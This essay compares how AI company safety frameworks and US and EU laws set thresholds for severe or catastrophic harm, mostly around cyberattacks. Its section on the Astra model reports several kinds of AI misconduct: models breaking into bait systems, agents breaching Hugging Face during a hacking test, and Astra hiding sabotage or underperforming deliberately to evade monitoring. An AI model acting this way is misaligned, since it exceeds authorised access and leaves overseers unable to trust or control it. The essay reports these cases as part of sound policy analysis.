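In a footnote, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or economic damage of "hundreds of billions of dollars". Denning's clear case of cyberterrorism, an attack that costs banks a billion dollars, would have to be at least 200 times as costly to meet the economic threshold.

A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, sets a much lower threshold. OpenAI wrote it to meet the company's obligations under California's and the European Union's AI rules. The risks it covers include a model materially contributing to "greater than 50 fatalities or $1 billion of property damages or losses" in a single incident, figures close to those in California's statute.

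The wording also differs. Grave injuries count towards the first document's figures but not the second's. The second replaces "economic damage" with "property damages or losses", and it is unclear whether "losses" covers only lost property. If it does, a hack that halts trading and costs businesses revenue might not count. The second document also requires the harm to come from a single incident, which the first does not specify. However, the second document's figures are only examples of severe harm, so a smaller harm could still qualify.

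The two documents also imply different trade-offs between lives and money. The lowest numbers that fit the wording of the *Preparedness Framework* are 2,000 casualties and $200 billion, or $100 million of damage per casualty. The newer document's figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion give $20 million per death, a fifth as much. OpenAI probably didn't intend to set an exchange rate in either document.

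The one reason OpenAI gives for its figures is that a high bar ensures the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. That explains why the bar is high, but not why OpenAI set it at thousands of deaths instead of hundreds, or at $200 billion instead of $50 billion. Anterola and colleagues complain that companies give little justification for their thresholds, and that complaint applies here.

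The monetary figures also probably have little effect on the capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts models into three tiers for cyber and biological risks. The top tier repeats the *Preparedness Framework*'s Critical level almost word for word, and the middle tier closely follows its High level. The capability thresholds are therefore nearly the same in both documents, even though the monetary threshold for severe harm is at least 200 times lower in the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

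OpenAI may simply have wanted to use one set of tests for both documents, since a model that helps a novice make a known pathogen could threaten fifty people or five thousand. This explanation is less convincing for cyber, because attacks did over a billion dollars of damage before capable AI models existed. If OpenAI had based the level of ability on a billion-dollar attack, it would probably have chosen a lower one than for an attack costing hundreds of billions. The descriptions of dangerous capabilities seem more likely to rest on expert judgement, with little influence from the harm figures.

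### Google's "severe" and "significant" harm

Google's framework, now at version 3.1, gives no figures for harm. Its main thresholds are "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A model reaches the cyber level if it helps enough with "high impact cyber attacks" to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google explains that "additional" means compared with a world without generative AI. The framework's glossary does not define "severe".

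The word "expected" is ambiguous too. Suppose a model raises the probability of an attack that would kill 100,000 people by one percentage point. Expected deaths rise by 1,000, though most likely nobody dies. Google could mean that the 1,000 expected deaths must count as severe harm, or that the 100,000 deaths in the attack must. On the second reading, even a tiny increase in the probability of such an attack might meet the threshold. A developer could resolve this by stating a minimum probability as well as a minimum harm.

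In April 2026 Google added a lower tier of "Tracked Capability Levels" for harm that is "significant but not severe". A model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of such harm. Google must then assess the risk that remains after safeguards and judge it acceptable before releasing the model to the public. For the upper tier, Google also requires a "safety case", a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, and recommends a level of security against theft of the model.

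A lower tier is good because it avoids treating everything short of a catastrophe as harmless. But Google applies it to only two areas, and one of them, models that could evade human oversight, is not a misuse risk. Google has no lower tier for cyber or manipulation, although it may extend it to more areas as its analysis develops.

As a result, a model that could help with a small chemical attack triggers the process, while one that could help with an equally harmful cyberattack may not. Suppose hackers could use a model to close a region's hospitals for a month. If Google judged this significant but not severe, its framework would require nothing, though its other safety policies might. A lower tier would arguably be most useful for cyber, since nearly all the cyberattacks that have done serious damage fell well short of a catastrophe.

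### Anthropic's "plain meaning"

In version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July 2026, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning", for the most severe harms that advanced AI could cause, and explicitly sets no numerical threshold. Its examples are "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Separate Anthropic documents cover laws that set specific thresholds.

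Anthropic's policy compares harm to a real event only once, in a footnote about new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, where it refers to events with consequences "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19". The pandemic killed millions of people, far more than the thousands in OpenAI's definition. It also closed schools and businesses around the world, and Anthropic doesn't specify which consequences it is comparing. The comparison doesn't apply to known weapons, for which the policy requires only "serious potential for catastrophic damages".

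Anthropic's definition seems to allow for economic collapse without physical damage, since "global systems" could include finance or communications. However, its capability thresholds rarely address non-physical harm. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that sabotage the organisations relying on them, and one concerns automated research. The last mentions disruption to the global balance of power, a political harm. None specifically covers using a model for cyberattacks or propaganda.

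Anthropic also ties its thresholds to safeguards more loosely than it once did. It used to commit to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026, it has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. It plans to keep or improve its existing protections against its models helping with known weapons, including classifiers that screen for dangerous requests and payments to outsiders who find ways around them. For more capable models, it recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety but does not prescribe particular controls.

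Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. OpenAI and Google also make allowances for what competitors do. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change, judge that the overall risk does not rise meaningfully, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google can treat a rival's poorly protected model as evidence that its own model adds little risk. These rules are understandable, but they mean that two models capable of the same harm can have different safeguards depending on what competitors have released.

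| Policy | Term for the worst harm | Figures | Non-physical harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Economic damage |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Severe harm | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion, in a single incident | Possibly economic loss; manipulation, without tiers |
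| Google, *Frontier Safety Framework* | Severe harm, with "significant" harm below it | None | Manipulation, if it leads to severe harm |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | Catastrophic risk | None, but one comparison with COVID-19 | Destabilised global systems |

### Google's harmful manipulation level

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Of these capability thresholds, it comes closest to covering non-physical harm, though Google still calls it exploratory.

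A model reaches Google's threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The words "systematically and substantially" exclude a chatbot that occasionally sways someone or nudges many people slightly. "Beliefs and behavior" appears to require both, so a rumour that frightened a city without changing what anyone did would not count. Google does not list the high-stakes contexts, but elections and medical decisions are obvious candidates.

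The change must also come about "over the course of interactions with the model". Read literally, this requires the victims to interact with the model themselves. A chatbot that persuades thousands of its users not to vote would fit, but a model that writes fake news for a propagandist to publish might not, because the readers never interact with it. Excluding such cases would be strange in a category about misuse, since propagandists usually work by publishing. Google's broader introduction to the category doesn't include this condition, so the company may not intend the literal reading.

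Finally, the manipulation must result in additional expected harm at a severe scale. Google therefore treats manipulation as a way of causing harm, not as a harm in itself. Pollitt's definition of cyberterrorism similarly requires an attack on data to result in violence, though Google does not specify what kind of harm must result.

If a chatbot persuaded a million people to refuse a vaccine during an epidemic, Google would presumably count the deaths that followed as severe harm. Google's text does not specify whether persuading a million people that an honest election was rigged would be a severe harm because of the lost trust alone, or only if riots followed. Straub used his example of the leaked browsing history to object to waiting for a physical result.

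Google says that manipulation causes harm more slowly than other misuse and that society can defend itself, and it treats both as reasons against very costly security. It still recommends the same security level for the manipulation threshold as for weapons and cyberattacks. Google's framework can therefore cover a slow harm, and the slowness affects only how strong the protection should be.

### Sudden or irreversible harm, and the removal of persuasion

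OpenAI makes speed part of the test for whether it tracks a risk at all. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, it tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria, which it adapted in part from Meta's framework:

- *Plausible*: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- *Measurable*: tests can closely follow the potential for that harm.
- *Severe*: the harm could reach the figures in the footnote.
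- *Net new*: nobody could have caused the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible can put it right.

The last criterion closely resembles the Frontier Model Forum's condition on speed and reversibility.

The fifth criterion requires a harm to be sudden or irreversible, so it excludes only harms that are both gradual and reversible. The rule makes sense because a company can release a model, watch for harms that build up over years, and respond while they can still be reversed, but it can't rely on this approach for an epidemic.

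The criterion's weakness is the word "feasible", which is satisfied if a remedy exists, even if no one is likely to apply it. A government could in principle correct a gradual loss of trust in elections, but it might not notice in time or agree on what to do. Harm spread over many small acts is especially likely to be correctable in principle but left uncorrected, because no single event prompts a response.

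OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk category until April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced that the company would instead handle it through its general rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. OpenAI argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion".

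OpenAI does not say which criterion persuasion fails. The sentence refers to its definition of severe harm, which suggests that persuasion fails on severity. A manipulated election might kill nobody, and the harm has no obvious monetary value. But OpenAI could also consider the harm gradual and fixable, or not new, because propaganda existed long before 2021. The last reason would be weak, since OpenAI also treats an outcome as new if AI makes it possible at a much larger scale or lower cost.

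In his post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds the argument "entirely unpersuasive". He accepts that persuasion calls for a response from society, but denies that this relieves OpenAI of responsibility. He points to the old Critical threshold, which described a model able to "convince almost anyone to take action" on a belief against their interests or nature. He also put the question to OpenAI's o3 model and received a recommendation to restore persuasion, at least as a research topic.

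He has a point about the extreme case. If a model could persuade almost anyone to do almost anything, it could persuade a power-station engineer to open the wrong valve or a bank official to move money, and the harm could be sudden and very large. The decision is easier to defend for ordinary political propaganda, where the harm is more gradual and much of the remedy lies outside the company.

Manipulation has since returned in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers influence operations, election interference and other campaigns that undermine democratic processes. This is broader than Google's text, since it does not require the victims to interact with the model. But OpenAI has set no tiers for manipulation, so it has not specified how persuasive a model would have to be before stricter safeguards apply. The company estimates the severity and probability of harm for the document's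 other three categories, but describes its approach to manipulation as still at an early stage. It thinks monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand.

### The first model at the Critical level

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to apply its upper cyber threshold for the first time. A model reaches this threshold if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

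On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model still in development. Before it was sure that Astra had reached this level, the company moved testing into isolated environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened the protection of its weights, the files that someone would have to steal to run it elsewhere. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements and began monitoring the model's reasoning and actions during training and testing.

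OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the designation on 1 September. Astra scored 100% on a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and while doing so found and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

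All of this evidence concerns what Astra could do. OpenAI did not have to show that anyone had used the model to cause harm, and its announcements do not estimate the deaths or financial losses that an attacker could cause with it. OpenAI used its figures for severe harm only when it wrote the threshold. Capability thresholds are supposed to work this way, but relying on them makes the missing step in the cyber category more important. The safeguards are stricter than OpenAI's own definition of severe harm requires if the link between finding flaws and causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage is weaker than the company supposes, and they came too late if much less capable models could already do that damage.

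The *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI describes a series of partial pauses. It stopped some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks, but this followed a separate incident in which AI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Smaller-scale work then continued under stricter controls, and a large training run restarted on 28 August. This may be consistent with the rule, because the halt need last only until OpenAI has specified the safeguards. But much of the response still depends on OpenAI's judgement, even though the threshold itself is fairly precise.

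OpenAI then added several safeguards against misuse. It trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably. In tests with "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve still got through, so OpenAI also uses automated classifiers and looks for abuse across a user's conversations. It refuses a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky. It limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first, with wider access for defenders to follow.

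The same capability also triggered safeguards against a risk separate from misuse, that the model itself might act without permission. OpenAI gave models very difficult hacking tasks and left nearby systems as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to break into the bait systems in 56% of tests, and Astra in none.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as safer than its predecessor in most respects but harder to monitor. When researchers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could sometimes hide sabotage or deliberately underperform without detection. OpenAI had concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". This judgement concerns probability as well as severity, and outsiders cannot check it against a number because OpenAI has not published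 the level of risk it would consider too high.

### Why the companies keep their scope narrow

The companies address harms outside these policies separately. OpenAI writes that its other safety measures address many less severe risks, and Google calls its framework a complement to its wider safety practices. Anthropic gives the fullest explanation for the policies' narrow scope in its Risk Report of February 2026. It argues that concentrating on a few risks produces more robust safeguards than analysing many thinly, and that some of these safeguards also work against other risks. Separate teams at Anthropic work on problems such as self-harm, users' delusions and the use of its models in cyberattacks.

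Anthropic prioritises highly probable threats that could do great damage and in which AI plays a clear part. It sometimes estimates "expected damages" by multiplying the size of each possible harm by its probability and adding up the results. This calculation does not favour catastrophes, so the narrow scope must come from Anthropic's other criteria and its decision to concentrate on catastrophic risk.

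One of those criteria gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change that. This would lower the priority of cyberterrorism, since researchers cannot agree on a single case of it. It would also lower the priority of biological terrorism, which has been rare, so Anthropic must think the exception applies there.

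A narrow scope makes sense because thorough tests are expensive, and companies would soon ignore a policy that promised to stop a release over every possible harm. But a narrow scope works only if other policies are strong enough to handle the harms it leaves out. A usage policy can ban political manipulation and a monitoring team can close accounts, but neither normally gives the company a reason to delay a model's release before anyone has misused it. Safeguards against harm just below the threshold may therefore be much weaker than those against harm just above it.

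Anthropic's treatment of cyberattacks is the most questionable case. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz calls it odd that the company's August 2026 report still left cyber risks out of its core threats. He understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks Anthropic has to deal with them in practice. In a policy proposal for regulating developers, Anthropic itself lists offensive cyber operations alongside biological weapons among the catastrophic risks that the law should prioritise, yet its own voluntary policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and none for cyberattacks.

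## Casualty and damage figures in AI laws

Google and Anthropic define the worst harms without figures, but laws in California, New York and Illinois set numerical thresholds. They define a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. The European Union's AI Act covers more kinds of harm but gives no figure for any of them.

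### How three states came to use the same figures

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage, or comparably grave threats to public safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024 and then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report led to SB 53. An analysis for the California State Assembly calls SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor", with a focus on transparency.

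An earlier version of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people, or $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property", according to another California State Assembly analysis. The text that Newsom signed, reproduced in AGORA's database as *California SB 53* (2025), lowers the number of people to 50 and refers instead to "damage to, or loss of, property". The Act opens with sixteen findings about AI and transparency, but none explains either figure.

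New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, with a threshold of 100 people. As City & State New York (2025) reported, Governor Kathy Hochul then opened negotiations with a proposal "nearly verbatim" to SB 53, and New York ended up with California's figures. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls SB 315's definition "virtually identical" to the other two. Because New York and Illinois largely adopted California's wording, the agreement among the three states is weak evidence that 50 is the right number.

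| Part | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California, New York and Illinois | EU "systemic risk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of harm | Casualties, damage, comparable grave harms | Death, serious injury, damage to or loss of property | Harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society; impact on the EU market |
| Amount | "Mass casualties" or $500 million | More than 50 people or more than $1 billion | "Significant impact" |
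| Unit | Could include a series of cyberattacks | A single incident | Effects that can spread at scale |
| Link | The model helps with a weapon, carries out or gives precise instructions for a cyberattack, or commits a crime with limited oversight | The model helps with a weapon, attacks or commits a crime unsupervised, or evades control | The risk is specific to the most capable general-purpose models |
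| Duty | Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a framework and follow it | Assess and reduce the risk |

The three states impose a modest duty on developers. In California, a developer with revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that describes how it sets capability thresholds and what it does to reduce catastrophic risks. It must follow that framework, but the Act does not prescribe particular safeguards or forbid the release of a dangerous model. The figures mainly determine which harms the framework has to address. An intermediate version of Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, adds a yearly outside audit of the developer's compliance.

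### Which uses of a model count

SB 53 covers an incident that kills 51 people only if the model contributed by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by evading the control of its developer or user, or by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

Only the part of the definition that covers help with weapons is plainly about misuse. Suppose a gang uses a model to break into a chain of hospitals, checks the model's work at every step, and 60 patients die. The attack falls outside the definition because people supervised it. If the gang had given the model a target and left it unsupervised, the same attack would probably count. This distinction is strange if the concern is misuse, but it makes sense if the legislators were thinking of AI that acts on its own. SB 1047 would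 have covered both attacks if the hospitals were critical infrastructure.

The Act also excludes risks from information that people can already find in similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore cite a textbook, but not a rival's chatbot, to show that a risk is excluded. This helps prevent the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum warns about. It is also stricter than the allowances that OpenAI and Google make for their competitors.

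New York's definition of catastrophic risk is worded slightly differently. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, it covers a model that evades control only if the model does so "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", which makes the definition circular.

### What counts as property

SB 53 defines property as "tangible or intangible property". Intangible property includes bank balances, shares and patents, so an attack can cross the threshold without causing physical damage. Disruption alone is not enough, because the attack has to damage property or deprive someone of it, and many of the costs of a cyberattack do not obviously fit that description.

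Stolen money is the easiest case. If an unsupervised AI agent steals $1.2 billion from customers' accounts, the customers or their banks have lost property, and theft is one of the listed crimes. It is less clear whether to subtract any money the banks later recover.

Encrypted data is harder to classify, because ransomware makes files unreadable without removing them. Even if a court treats data as property, the Act does not specify whether a temporary loss is enough. The *Tallinn Manual* records a split among its experts over a similar question about systems that stop working. A victim that pays a ransom has clearly lost money, but one that restores its files from backups instead may have lost very little that counts under the Act.

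Part of the cost of restoring systems probably counts as property damage. Courts often measure such damage by the cost of repair, which would include rebuilding a wiped server. Overtime for nurses who keep records on paper in the meantime is also a cost of the attack, but it is not a repair cost.

Lost income is the least likely to count as a loss of property, since a shop never owned the sales it would have made. In 2024 California's Supreme Court ruled in an insurance dispute involving a concert promoter that had closed its venues during the COVID-19 pandemic. It held that the virus's presence does not generally amount to "direct physical loss or damage to property". SB 53 leaves out the word "physical", so a court could read it more broadly, but the loss would still have to be a loss of property.

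Shares raise the opposite problem because they are intangible property, and a 0.1% fall in the share price of a company worth $1 trillion erases $1 billion in value. Read literally, California's definition might count such a small fall in a share price as a catastrophe. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July 2026 that borrows most of California's definition, rules this out by excluding "the loss of value of equity".

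Most researchers in the 2017 survey called a hack that shuts down a stock exchange cyberterrorism. If trading stopped for two weeks, brokers would lose commissions, companies would be unable to raise money, and share prices would probably fall. Nearly all of these losses would be in income, opportunity or equity value, so the total could be far more than $1 billion and still include very little damage to property as the federal bill defines it. More of the losses from a January blackout would count, because burst pipes and spoiled food are property damage, though lost wages are not.

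The states have accepted that harm can be intangible, but they still measure economic harm by what happens to people's property, so the old dispute over physical damage continues in a new form. The earlier version's phrase "rights in money or property" might have given a court more room to include income promised under a contract. A legislature that wants to include lost income could write "economic loss".

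### One incident or many

SB 53 does not define "single incident". WannaCry would presumably be one, since a single program spread around the world within days. It is harder to classify a campaign in which an unsupervised model attacks a different hospital every week for a year and does $30 million of damage each time. The 52 attacks would do $1.56 billion of damage in total, which crosses the threshold if they count as a single incident but not if each counts separately.

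After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center and its insurers went to court over whether two planes hitting two towers were one "occurrence" or two. About $3.5 billion depended on the answer. Juries reached different answers for different insurers, partly because the policies were worded differently. A court applying SB 53 would have even less wording to help it decide whether harms came from one incident or several.

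Legislators could drop the requirement that the harm come from a single incident. A June 2026 draft of a federal bill, the Great American AI Act, does not include it, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison of the draft with the state laws by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. Dropping the requirement would let a regulator add up the harm from several hospital attacks without deciding whether they were one incident. It would also leave open which period and which users the total should cover.

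### The EU's systemic risks

The AI Act's rough equivalent of catastrophic risk is "systemic risk". This risk comes from the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". The harm must also be able to spread at scale. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations has such capabilities, but it sets no numerical threshold for the harm.

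Developers can sign the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also look for others. Unlike SB 53, the Code covers a model that helps a human hacker, and it covers manipulation of large populations even if no one dies. Signatories decide how much risk is acceptable, subject to the Commission's scrutiny, so the Code sets no common severity threshold.

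### Incidents that a developer must report

A developer uses the definition of catastrophic or systemic risk when it writes its framework, before anything has gone wrong. A separate definition determines what it must report after an incident.

| Rule | Incidents that count | Normal deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | Theft of model weights or loss of control, if someone is hurt or killed; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows higher catastrophic risk | 15 days |
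| New York | Largely the same | 72 hours |
| Illinois | Largely the same | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws that protect fundamental rights; serious cybersecurity breach | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent danger of death or serious injury must tell the relevant authority within 24 hours. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes New York's version of this duty.

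In California, a developer must report a theft of model weights if it injures even one person. The threshold for ordinary misuse may be much higher, because the developer must report "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". Suppose terrorists use expert help from a model to release a pathogen that kills ten people. The developer may have to report this because the release could have killed more than 50 people, or may not have to because the catastrophic risk did not materialise unless that many died. By comparison, an American employer must report a single death at work within eight hours.

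Requiring injury also delays warnings. If spies copy a model's weights but nobody has been hurt yet, California does not require the developer to report the theft, although a warning would be most useful then. The July version of the FRONTIER Act removes this condition and requires developers to report any unauthorised access to the weights and any loss of control. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the June draft did not require actual harm either, though that draft left out models that deceive their developers.

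The EU's rule comes closest to Straub's position that serious harm need not be physical. The Code counts serious harm to mental health, whereas California's law counts injuries only if they are "bodily". The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" also includes breaches of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. If hackers used a model to steal and publish ten million people's browsing histories, they would almost certainly break data protection law. In California, the same leak would count only if it physically hurt someone or cost over $1 billion.

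However, the rights clause is hard to apply. A developer can test whether a model helps a novice make a virus, but not whether a recruiter will use it to filter out pregnant applicants. Even after the fact, a court could take years to decide whether the recruiter broke the law, while the Code gives the developer 15 days to report. The clause also sets no minimum severity. The AI Act requires harm to health and property to be "serious" but does not require this of infringements of rights, so one unlawful rejection could count.

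The infrastructure clause has the opposite fault, because it requires disruption to be serious "and irreversible". Read literally, it would exclude a three-week power cut because the power came back. The EU's own rule for industrial accidents can cover an outage of just over two hours.

### Fixed numbers and verbal standards

The main argument for figures is certainty. A court can count 51 deaths without deciding whether they were "catastrophic", and a developer cannot avoid its duties by arguing for a narrower meaning of the word. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post about the FRONTIER Act, guesses that the bill's thresholds are "as low as they think they can get away with", but still welcomes them.

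A numerical threshold provides certainty mostly after the harm has occurred. Before releasing a model, a developer has to judge whether there is a "foreseeable and material risk" of more than 50 casualties, and SB 53 doesn't specify what probability counts as "material". For example, one model might have a 1% chance of contributing to an attack that kills 5,000 people, and another a 40% chance of contributing to one that kills 40. It is unclear whether the first risk is material, while the second falls outside the definition at any probability because 40 casualties is below the threshold.

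Fixed figures also create odd boundaries. A serious injury counts as much as a death. The casualty and damage figures don't combine, so an attack that kills 45 people and destroys $900 million of property meets neither threshold. Inflation gradually lowers the damage threshold in real terms, but not the casualty threshold. At 3% a year, $1 billion will be worth about $744 million in today's money after ten years. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer" every year, but not the definition of "catastrophic risk."

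A standard stated in words avoids these boundaries and can include harms that can't be measured in money. However, someone has to interpret it, and a developer may not know in advance how a regulator will do so. Legislators could reduce this problem by setting figures for deaths and economic loss and describing a minimum level of disruption, such as a region's hospitals losing emergency care for a day.

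### The federal bills

Congress has considered both numerical thresholds and definitions that describe harms in words. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill, describes harms in words, including threats to critical infrastructure and serious erosion of civil liberties, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the think tank CSIS, states that all current US bills use high casualty or economic thresholds, while the EU includes harm to infrastructure, rights and the environment. If that statement covers federal bills, the Senate bill is an exception.

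The July FRONTIER Act keeps the states' figures and the single-incident requirement but adds "cyber weapon" to the kinds of weapon a model might help with, as long as its help is not publicly available. This closes much of the gap for supervised hacking. In the hospital example, the gang's checks on the model would no longer matter if the model had helped develop such a weapon.

The bill also addresses how much risk is acceptable, which the state laws leave to developers. Outside auditors would check whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. This rule is at least explicit, but a very dangerous model could pass if its developer predicted large enough benefits, and the people who benefit might not be the ones at risk.

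In October 2026, a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress used the same figures to limit the government's power to block AI models. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports the complaint that companies would be dictating "acceptable body counts". This complaint is unfair to thresholds in general, because a rule about when to publish a framework does not make 49 deaths acceptable. It is stronger against a threshold that limits when the government can intervene. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it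 is now.

By early December three other bills were under discussion: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would let the government block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. MONITOR would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Under SAFE, government evaluators would test models against federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could stop a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

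Representative Sara Jacobs, one of SAFE's sponsors, describes its emergency power as a way to stop models that "pose a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). If the final law used those words without a figure, an official would not have to predict 51 casualties before acting against a model that threatened a regional hospital network. The word "immediate" would still make it hard to act against a harm that builds slowly.

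## Applying the sufficient-harm test to a single AI-enabled attack

The sufficient-harm test is easiest to apply to an attack with identifiable victims and a clear start and end. The four cases below are a ransomware attack on a London blood-testing company, an espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude, a hypothetical mass release of intimate medical records, and a hypothetical four-day payments outage. The official accounts of the London attack do not mention AI, so we assume for comparison that the gang used a frontier model to carry it out.

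The table covers only the harm. It leaves out Straub's condition that the attackers be non-state agents and SB 53's condition that a model used for hacking act without human supervision.

| Case | Physical-damage test | Disruption test | Sufficient-harm test | OpenAI's severe-harm figures | SB 53's figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware at Synnovis, 2024 | Yes, if delayed care counts as injury | Yes | Probably | No | No |
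| AI-assisted espionage, 2025 | No | No | Only if it compromised national security | No | No |
| Release of a million intimate medical records | No | No | Yes | Probably not | Only if mental illness is a "serious injury" |
| Four-day payments outage | No | Yes | Probably | No | Only if lost income is lost property |

None of the four cases reaches OpenAI's figures of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The sufficient-harm test gives a different result from both older tests only in the medical records case and possibly the espionage case.

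### What investigators established about the Synnovis death

Synnovis runs blood tests and other pathology services for the NHS, mainly in south-east London. On 3 June 2024 a Russian gang called Qilin encrypted Synnovis's files. GPs in six boroughs could not order blood tests, and hospitals had to divert some operations that might need a transfusion. By late September the two main hospital trusts had postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to NHS England's *Update on cyber incident clinical impact in south east London* (2024). Services did not fully recover until December.

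A year after the attack, the trust that runs King's College Hospital confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption. Its investigation found that the attack had caused a long wait for a blood test result, which contributed to the death. Claims Journal's *Cyberattack on UK Health Firm Contributed to Patient Death* (2025) describes this as the first known case in which health officials publicly confirmed that a cyberattack had caused or contributed to a death. The finding does not establish that a prompt result would have saved the patient. Synnovis's chief executive called the attack "one of the contributing factors".

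If a physical-damage test required the attack to be the main cause of a death, the Synnovis attack might fail it. But the test also covers injury, and the attack harmed other patients. Digital Health's *Synnovis cyber attack caused two cases of severe patient harm* (2025) reports that the local NHS first recorded five cases of moderate harm, 114 of low harm and none of severe harm. Later data showed two severe cases, 11 moderate ones and more than 120 low ones. Patient Safety Learning's *Nearly 200 patients harmed in major cyber attack* (2025) reports that by June 2025 managers had confirmed one severe case, 14 moderate and 155 low. The fall from two severe cases to one may only reflect different ways of collecting the data.

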